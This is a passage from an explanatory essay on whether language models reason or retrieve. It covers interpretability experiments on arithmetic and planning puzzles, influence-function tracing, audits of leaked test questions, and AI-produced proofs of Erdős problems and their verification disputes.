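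The feature for adding 6 and 9 is more than a memory of particular sums. It is also active when Claude predicts the date of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before volume 1 was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead.

Lindsey and colleagues also studied questions that require an intermediate fact. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude could recall a similar sentence or first identify the state as Texas. The researchers found features for Texas that contributed to the answer "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The intermediate fact therefore affected the answer, although a more direct association also contributed.

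These experiments are selected successes. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The experiments show that Claude can use an intermediate fact or combine two partial calculations, but not how often it does so.

### When heuristics become an algorithm

A collection of heuristics can be an algorithm if it covers every case. Llama3-8B has a single token for each number from 0 to 1,000. Three rules that give a number's remainders on division by 7, 11 and 13 are enough to identify any number in this range, because 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001. In the calculation 226 − 68, for example, 226 leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 7, and 68 leaves 5. Subtracting these gives −3, and adding 7 gives the answer's remainder, 4. The other two rules give remainders of 4 and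 2, and 158 is the only number from 0 to 1,000 with all three remainders.

Each rule alone leaves many possible answers, but together they always give the right one. The rotation network works in much the same way, since no single circle separates the right answer clearly from the rest. Claude's two paths would also be an algorithm for two-digit sums if the table of last digits were complete and the estimate were always within 4 of the true sum, as it is for 36 + 59, where it is off by 3.

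So the number of rules matters less than whether they cover every case and together determine the right answer. Llama's rules fall short, since it makes mistakes even on numbers it has single tokens for. The number of possible problems also matters. Addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 problems, and the rotation network's method covers all of them. Ordinary addition has no largest problem, so a fixed set of rules about ranges will eventually fail to cover larger numbers. A model that applies a small table of digit sums column by column can keep adding longer numbers.

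Finding heuristics inside a model that solves the Tower of Hanoi would not show that it must fail on larger towers. Researchers would have to find cases that the heuristics don't cover and check that the model fails on them.

### How QwQ-32B represents renamed actions

Unlike arithmetic, which uses familiar symbols, disguised planning puzzles test whether a model can build an internal representation of words whose meaning it has to work out. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, studied QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, on 300 four-block puzzles. QwQ solved 96% in plain Blocksworld but only about a third in Mystery Blocksworld, which renames the actions so that "pick up" might become "attack".

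The researchers wrote 14 more sets of names, and QwQ's accuracy ranged from 5% to 47%. It did worst when the new words formed a coherent story of their own, such as planting and harvesting, or suggested actions that undo each other, such as opening and closing. Misleading meanings seem harder to ignore when they fit together.

In the set that used random strings, which should have been the most thorough disguise, QwQ recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated the strings back into the usual actions. Its chain of thought took about 2,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for the other sets. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that QwQ's training data included a version of Mystery Blocksworld, and they left this set out of the analysis. They saw no such recognition in the chains of thought for the other sets, though QwQ may still have recognised the puzzle there.

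To follow how the representations changed, the researchers recorded QwQ's activations wherever it wrote the name of an action. They averaged these over short stretches of text, then subtracted the average for all the actions to isolate what was distinctive about each. If QwQ was learning what the renamed actions did, the representation of "attack" in a version where it meant "pick up" should come to resemble that of whatever word meant "pick up" in another version.

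The similarity increased over about the first 7,000 tokens, then levelled off around when QwQ usually moved from examining single actions to combining them into sequences. Representations of words for the same action became more alike than those of words for different actions. As QwQ worked on plain Blocksworld, its representations moved towards the same pattern, so the change is not only a response to strange names.

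Similarity alone doesn't show that the new representations help. By token 7,000, words for the same action have appeared in many similar sentences, which could make their activations similar whether or not QwQ uses those activations to plan. The researchers therefore took refined representations from successful attempts and mixed them in early in the chain of thought, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, on 100 puzzles they had set aside.

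Accuracy rose by up to about 10 percentage points for some sets of names, and by less on average. From layer 20 onwards, representations averaged across all the sets of names helped most, those from the same set helped less, and random vectors helped least. Averaging should keep what the different names have in common and remove what is specific to each one, so this is good evidence that QwQ can use a representation of an action that does not depend on its name.

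Adding random vectors in the early layers also raised accuracy, probably because noise disrupts the misleading everyday meanings of the words. Part of the benefit of the averaged representations may therefore come from weakening the usual meaning of "attack" rather than from learning its meaning in the puzzle. The evidence for learning is how much more the averaged representations raise accuracy than noise does.

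Two other interventions had weaker results. When the researchers replaced the representations of the actions with averaged ones, QwQ did better if each action got its own average than if the averages were shuffled. But it remained reasonably accurate even when every action got the same vector, perhaps because it could recover the differences from the surrounding text. Subtracting the refined representations lowered accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points more than subtracting shuffled ones, even at the most favourable choice of layers.

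The adaptation also occurs in QwQ's base model, which had no reasoning training. When the base model processed QwQ's chains of thought, its representations changed in much the same way, but slightly more slowly. It seems able to form the representations but does not write the long text that produces them. This fits the view that a reasoning model's advantage comes partly from the extra text it generates and then processes.

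The study is evidence that QwQ does more than match a puzzle's wording to text it has seen, but it reveals much less about how QwQ plans. A model could represent "pick up" correctly and still choose actions by poor heuristics, and QwQ failed on most of the disguised puzzles.

### One direction for reasoning?

A more ambitious claim is that a single pattern of activity determines whether a model reasons or remembers. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared activations on questions that mostly need reasoning, such as "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?", with those on questions that mostly need recall, such as the capital of the United States. At each layer, they calculated

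direction = average for reasoning questions − average for recall questions.

A model's activations on a question can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The difference between its activations on recall questions and on reasoning questions is then an arrow from one group of points to the other. In four families of small models, the two kinds of question fell toward opposite ends of this arrow. Coding problems, which need both recall and reasoning, fell near the middle.

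The researchers then pushed activations along the arrow while the models answered. This raised Gemma2-9B's accuracy from 29.2% to 44.7% on one set of reasoning questions, but only from 61.9% to 63.5% on the school maths problems of GSM8K. Mistral-7B did not improve on a multilingual version of those problems. Pushing the other way usually helped with recall questions. The researchers chose which way to push based on the type of question, so the models had some outside help.

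The most relevant result concerns GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K problems. Pushing the models away from the reasoning side hurt their performance more on the changed problems than on the originals. We would expect this if the models partly remembered the originals, but also if the changed problems were harder and performance on them was therefore easier to disrupt.

The two groups of questions differ in subject as well as in the need to reason. Most of the reasoning questions are about maths and science, while most of the recall questions are about people, places and culture. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (August 2026), Nabi examined how much this matters, using Qwen3-0.6B and 400 questions chosen so that the two groups had similar lengths. A single direction inside the model separated the groups with 99.75% accuracy, but a classifier that saw only which words each question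 contained reached 96%. The direction may therefore largely reflect the subject of the question.

Nabi also compared the model with a version that other developers had trained further by reinforcement learning. A single direction still separated the questions almost perfectly, but the direction had changed. The average cosine between the old and new directions was 0.45, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. A researcher who assumed the original direction still measured reasoning after this training could be badly misled.

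This was a single researcher's study of one very small model. It included no interventions, so it does not refute Hong and colleagues' finding that the direction affects accuracy. But it shows that separating two sets of questions is a poor way to establish what the direction represents. A fairer test would use questions that share the same vocabulary and differ only in familiarity, such as three-disk Hanoi problems that start from either the usual tower or scattered positions.

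### Plans and boards

A model that solves a planning puzzle in a single pass would need an internal record of where things are and what its next goal is. Lindsey and colleagues found something like this when Claude wrote rhyming couplets. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the next line. Altering these features at the line break changed the last word of the next line, but altering them at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found such features in about half the poems they examined.

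Evidence from a board game is harder to interpret. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines models trained by reinforcement learning on a game with a three-by-three board. In one example, the model described the board as having two Os and one empty square when it actually had one O and six empty squares, yet the model chose an optimal move. The paper presents such cases as a sign that the model was responding to features of the prompt rather than searching through moves on an internal board.

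A false description is weak evidence that the model lacks an accurate record of the board, because Claude also gave a false description of how it added. The model might keep such a record but fail to put it into words. According to the paper, measurements inside the network have to settle the question.

An optimal move can be weak evidence too. In another example, the model wrote out a plan to force a win on a board with two empty squares. The number of pieces suggests that it is O's turn. If so, and if the game follows the ordinary rules of noughts and crosses, O loses whichever square it takes. Both moves are then equally good, so choosing either is not evidence of planning.

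### A test for the Tower of Hanoi

An internal test for the Tower of Hanoi would look for the variables a particular method needs, such as the disk positions, the current sub-goal or, for Olive's rule, whether the move is odd- or even-numbered. The binary method that Allouche and Shallit describe needs only the move number.

Suppose a model has made the first two moves of the three-disk puzzle, leaving disk 1 on C, disk 2 on B and disk 3 on A. The right next move puts disk 1 on B so that disk 3 can go to C. The researcher then changes one internal variable but not the prompt. The table shows the move each method should then produce.

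| Method | Record of disk 3 changed from A to C | Move number changed from 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Working out the move from the position | Disk 1 to A | No change |
| Following a stored stack of sub-goals | No change | No change |
| Olive's rule | No change | Disk 2 to A |
| Binary digits of the move number, or a memorised list | No change | Disk 3 to C |

If disk 3 were already on C, disk 2 would have to move there too, so disk 1 would first have to move out of the way to A. This move is also legal on the real board, which makes the result easier to interpret. A model that was merely confused might choose any move, even an illegal one.

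Testing whether a model stores a stack of sub-goals requires a separate intervention. At the start of the puzzle, the current sub-goal is to move disks 1 and 2 from A to B, and the first move takes disk 1 to C. Suppose the researcher changes the sub-goal's destination from B to C. A model that follows the sub-goal should now move disk 1 to B, then disk 2 to C. A model that simply repeated the new destination would move disk 1 to C.

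Futuhi and Sturtevant's small planner would be the easiest place to start, because its current instruction is written out in its input and researchers know exactly what the planner should do with it. In a large model, they would first have to find the variables. They could train probes on many positions, holding out some positions and tower heights for testing, and then patch activations between pairs of prompts that differ in only one variable. Raju and Netrapalli's prompt, which supplies the binary rule, would be a useful comparison. A model that follows the rule should depend on the move number, even if a probe can also find the disks' positions.

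The main practical difficulty is that a model can often recover the information that the researcher has changed. The earlier moves are still in the text, so the model may work out the true position from them again in later layers or at later tokens. If changing the record of disk 3 has no effect, the model may not use that record, or it may have another copy elsewhere. The researcher would have to change the record wherever a probe finds it, check with another probe that the change has lasted, and compare the result with random changes of the same size. If the model writes out the board after every move, the most important record may be in the text, where the researcher can edit it directly.

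The predictions should also hold for several tower heights and for scattered starting positions, since a model may use one method for small towers and another for large ones. Kharlapenko and colleagues expect their findings about QwQ to extend to the Tower of Hanoi but have not tested this. Even if a model passed the whole test, researchers could not tell from its activations where it got the method.

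## Training-data tracing and unsolved problems

To find out where a model got its method, researchers can estimate which training documents contributed most to an answer, or search the training data for copies of the test questions. They can also give the model unsolved problems, whose answers are unlikely to be in the training data.

### Estimating a document's influence

The most direct way to find out whether a document affected a model is to delete it from the training data, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for millions of documents would take far too much computation. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining, by calculating how the weights would shift if one document counted slightly more or less in training.

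For example, suppose a model has a single weight, which is the number it predicts for each of three training examples, 2, 4 and 9. Training minimises the average squared error, so the model predicts their average, 5. The example 9 is 4 above that and makes up a third of the data, so the estimate is that deleting it would lower the prediction by 4/3. The prediction would actually fall by 2, to 3, the average of 2 and 4. The estimate is poor because the deleted example is such a large share of the data. With a million examples, it would be off by about one part in a million.

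For a language model, the formula is

influence of document *x* = −∇*f* ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*).

Here *L*(*x*) is the model's error on the document, *f* is the logarithm of the probability of the answer, and ∇ stands for how fast each changes as the weights change. *H* describes the curvature of the total training error. A document scores highly if learning from it makes the answer more probable. For a model with 7 billion weights, *H* has about 5 × 10^19 entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

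### Answers and procedures

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used this method on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. It ranked 5 million documents from the models' pre-training data by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The factual questions included one about the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions were simple maths problems, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line between two points, or solving a linear equation.

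The researchers also tested whether high scores reflected real influence by removing the highest-scoring documents from a model's fine-tuning data and retraining it. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

| | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 55% | 30% |
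| Reasoning questions with the answer there | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions with a formula or program for slopes in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The 7.4% seems inconsistent with the paper's count of two such cases, since two out of 40 is 5%. The contrast with factual questions is large with either figure. Missing answers in the data can't alone explain it, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a partial search found documents that contained the result of a step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, but these documents were not among the most influential.

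Documents that influenced the models' answers to one slope question also tended to influence their answers to other slope questions with different numbers. For factual questions, the models mostly relied on a separate set of documents for each answer. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from many examples and applied them to new numbers.

One weakness is that Ruis and colleagues measured influence on the whole written solution, most of which is explanation. A document full of worked examples could make the explanation more probable without affecting how the model calculates. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, described the school method of addition while using a different one. As a control, Ruis and colleagues tested questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and mostly found no shared influence. They attribute most of the overlap between reasoning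 questions to the procedure and some of it to the format of the steps.

The 5 million documents were also only a sample of the training data, so they might not have included a rare page with the exact answer. Ruis and colleagues reply that a model is unlikely to depend on rare pages to subtract small numbers. This argument is convincing for easy arithmetic, but less so for a puzzle with few published solutions.

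Given these results, "retrieval" poorly describes what the two models did, if it means recalling a stored answer. The models seem to have learned a method from documents and then carried it out, which is the fourth of the five possibilities (executing a known algorithm).

Ruis and colleagues build on a 2023 study by Roger Grosse and others, who traced answers from models with up to 50 billion weights back to training documents. The larger models drew on documents with a more abstract connection to the answer. Outsiders can't do the same for leading models without access to their training data.

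Another approach is to change the training data and see what the model learns. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) first trained small models on sequences produced by simple algorithms, and found that different kinds of sequence improved different abilities. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that a short phase of such training helps larger models later learn from ordinary language, code and maths. This is more direct evidence that procedures can carry over from one kind of data to another, although it doesn't show which procedures an ordinary model has learned.

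### Looking for leaked test questions

For many tests, the first thing to check is whether the questions were in the model's training data. If researchers have that data, they can search it for long runs of words from the test. Otherwise they can search the web, or hide part of a question and see whether the model can restore it.

In March 2026, Reddy and Karmakar published *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, an audit that used both of these substitutes. The audit covered 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test spanning 57 subjects, and six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. For each question, they searched the web and read the top five results. They counted the question as contaminated if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in those results along with the correct answer. By this measure, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated.

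In the second test, each model had to write a wrong option that had been hidden or fill in a word removed from the question. On average, the models restored enough of the text to flag 72.5% of the questions.

The first figure may be too low, because a web search covers only part of what a model has read. The second is probably too high, because Reddy and Karmakar compare the models with random guessing, which would almost never find the missing word. Language models learn to fill in words from context during training, and they can often do it without having seen the sentence. Some options are also easy to guess. If three of them are "I only", "II only" and "both I and II", the fourth is probably "neither". A better baseline would be new questions in the same style, written after the models were trained.

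Reddy and Karmakar also had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions to describe the key people and things indirectly instead of naming them. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points across the models. Their breakdown by subject gives an average fall of 11.5 points for the same experiment, and they don't explain the difference. The rewritten questions may also have been harder. GPT-4o, which rewrote them, was the only model whose accuracy didn't fall.

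The results for DeepSeek-R1 look like a technical fault. The model got only 29.2% of the original questions right, barely better than guessing among four options, and never restored a missing word or option exactly. A problem with reading its replies would explain this more simply than the special form of memorisation that Reddy and Karmakar propose.

They also estimate that contamination raised scores by 3 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the subject area. They calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the share of contaminated questions and by 0.4, so they assumed that contamination helps instead of measuring whether it does.

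The audit gives good reason to distrust scores on old public tests, but it can't show how a model answered any particular question. The arithmetic results of Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may work out an answer even when the answer was in its training data.

### Ten solutions that already existed

Unsolved problems should avoid contamination if they really are unsolved. Many of the problems companies have used come from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who posed a very large number. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects Erdős's problems on a website.

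In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". Bloom's website lists a problem as open if he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers he had missed. Weil deleted his post.

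GPT-5's success was therefore a useful case of retrieval in the everyday sense. The mathematician Terence Tao thought literature search was the most immediate use of AI in mathematics, because relevant papers are often scattered and use different terms. The episode also shows that experts may not know whether an answer exists. Anyone who concludes that a model reasoned because it solved an open problem first has to establish that nobody had already solved it.

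### The unit distance problem

The May 2026 result is much better evidence. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Three points in an equilateral triangle with sides of one unit give three pairs. He conjectured that this maximum grows only barely faster than *n*, staying below *n*^(1+δ) for any positive δ once *n* is large enough.

An OpenAI model disproved this. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the model found an infinite family of arrangements with *n*^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ, which the mathematician Will Sawin later put at 0.014. The extra factor *n*^0.014 is only about 1.2 for a million points, but it grows without limit as *n* increases. Quanta Magazine reports that the model solved the problem in one shot. Before announcing the result, OpenAI sent the proof to independent mathematicians, who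 wrote a 19-page companion paper.

Bloom, who had corrected the claims about GPT-5, accepts that this one is different. In Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), *FrontierMath Erdős*, he says that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and needed only simple changes to familiar techniques. But he calls the solutions to the unit distance problem and two other famous problems a watershed, because mathematicians had written many papers on them without settling them.

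In August, OpenAI announced ten more results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean, a programming language that checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones. As SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

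The announcement didn't show how often the model fails. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also tried other major problems without success, but the company didn't disclose how many. Tao had complained about this kind of reporting in AI mathematics in a lecture that July: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Ten solutions in twelve attempts would suggest a fairly reliable method, while ten in ten thousand might reflect a few lucky combinations of ideas.

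### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

FrontierMath Erdős, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI, addresses this by fixing the list of problems beforehand. Bloom selected 68 conjectures that he considered especially interesting and difficult, all open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean without human help, within a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

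Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra brought its total to five in further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. All attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with roughly $10,000 in the main run.

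One of the extra solutions concerns a question that Erdős dated to 1931, about sets of *n* whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two {1, 2, 4, 8} have this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra disproved this by showing that it can be as small a fraction of 2^*n* as you like.

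The models are unlikely to have recalled stored proofs, for three reasons. The models Epoch AI has tested have published knowledge cutoffs no later than June 2026, before the first known solution to any of the problems. Most of the problems had also received a lot of attention, so an overlooked solution is less likely than it was for the obscure problems of 2025. And when Astra solved a problem more than once, it didn't always use the same proof. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that its six solutions to one problem contain three distinct arguments, and its four solutions to another also contain three.

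Repeated attempts give some idea of how much the successes depended on luck. Astra solved those two problems every time, but two others only once in three attempts. It failed all 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining problems. However, the test may underestimate its ability, because a model can find a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced largely by an unreleased model, covering 372 families of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems and that OpenAI published the results the company considered significant. If each family represents one solved problem, the success rate is about 9%. The real rate could be higher, because OpenAI left out lesser results,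 or lower, because some of the proofs may be wrong.

Bloom's list is a better check because OpenAI didn't choose the problems on it. By 29 October, people and models had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them through this release. But the page doesn't list how many attempts OpenAI made or what they cost.

Verification was far from complete when the manuscripts came out. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

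Mathematicians who have looked at the manuscripts disagree about their quality. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most to be right or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some as AI rubbish. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he read cited other people's work better. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release marked a new era for mathematics.

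Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London examined 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant and found that only one had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

A mistake in a manuscript doesn't necessarily make its result false. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI tool for checking proofs, found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, including one on unit distances. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed, but the main conclusions survived after revision. This account comes from the tool's developers, who have an interest in its success. It is consistent with results on long puzzles, where a model can have a sound approach and still make slips.

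A Lean proof can also differ from the argument it is supposed to verify. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. *Studying proof data with proof theory* describes a preprint in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue that parts of the written proof don't match the Lean version, though they don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

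The origin of the Navier–Stokes solution is also in dispute. According to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies it. A model could have had help from unpublished work even if no solution had been published, so outsiders would need records of its training data and inputs to settle the matter.

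### New combinations of old methods

A model can't have recalled the answer to a new problem, but it may have recalled every technique in the proof and combined them. Adamczewski and Bloom make this point about their own test. They warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to an existing method, and that experts may need a long time to tell a new idea from repackaged work.

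Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture, open since 1962, is short enough to illustrate such a combination. The conjecture is about graphs, which are sets of points joined by links, and trees, which are connected graphs with no loops. It states that a graph with *n* points and more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 links contains every possible tree with *k* points, where *k* is at most *n*. For *k* = 3, the only tree is a chain of three points. If a graph doesn't contain this chain, no two of its links share a point, so it has at most *n*/2 links, which agrees with the conjecture.

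Astra's proof counts the same thing in two ways. List the *n* points in every possible order, and in each list count the points that have a link to the first one. If the graph has *m* links, the total is exactly

2*m*(*n* − 1)!,

because there are 2*m* ways to choose a linked pair and decide which comes first, *n* − 1 places for the other point, and (*n* − 2)! orders for the rest. Astra also proved, by building up the tree step by step, that if the graph doesn't contain the tree, the total is at most

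(*k* − 2)*n*!.

Dividing both by 2(*n* − 1)! gives *m* ≤ (*k* − 2)*n*/2. So a graph with more links than that must contain the tree.

Counting in two ways and building up step by step are standard techniques that a model could have learned from many textbooks. The hard part was finding a quantity for which both counts work. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the result as "surprisingly short and elegant". A model that only recalled techniques would still have had to choose these two and find that quantity.

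Human mathematicians also work largely with methods learned from others. If combining known methods counts as retrieval, then much of published mathematics is retrieval too, and the word no longer distinguishes a model that solves an open problem from one that recites an answer. Trying combinations and checking them is a way of solving a problem, even if a model tries far more of them than a person could. The results don't support Bubeck's stronger claim that a model reasons as a human would, because a very different search could produce the same proof.

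It is more useful to ask how far a proof goes beyond what the model had learned. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) has started to sort the ideas in OpenAI's October manuscripts into established tools, new combinations of them, and new tools. The classifications are provisional, and Xie didn't check the proofs.

Peter Sarnak has proposed a stricter experiment, which *From Solvers to Research* (2026) calls the "AlphaZero Test". A program would have to settle the Ramanujan conjecture, a number theory conjecture that mathematicians proved in the 1970s. It would get only an elementary description of the conjecture, with no existing theory or other outside data. Success would rule out both recalling the answer and recombining published methods. But no mathematician has worked under such conditions, so failure would not show that a model reasons less well than people do. A more practical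 version for language models would leave one technique out of the training data and test whether the model can reinvent it.
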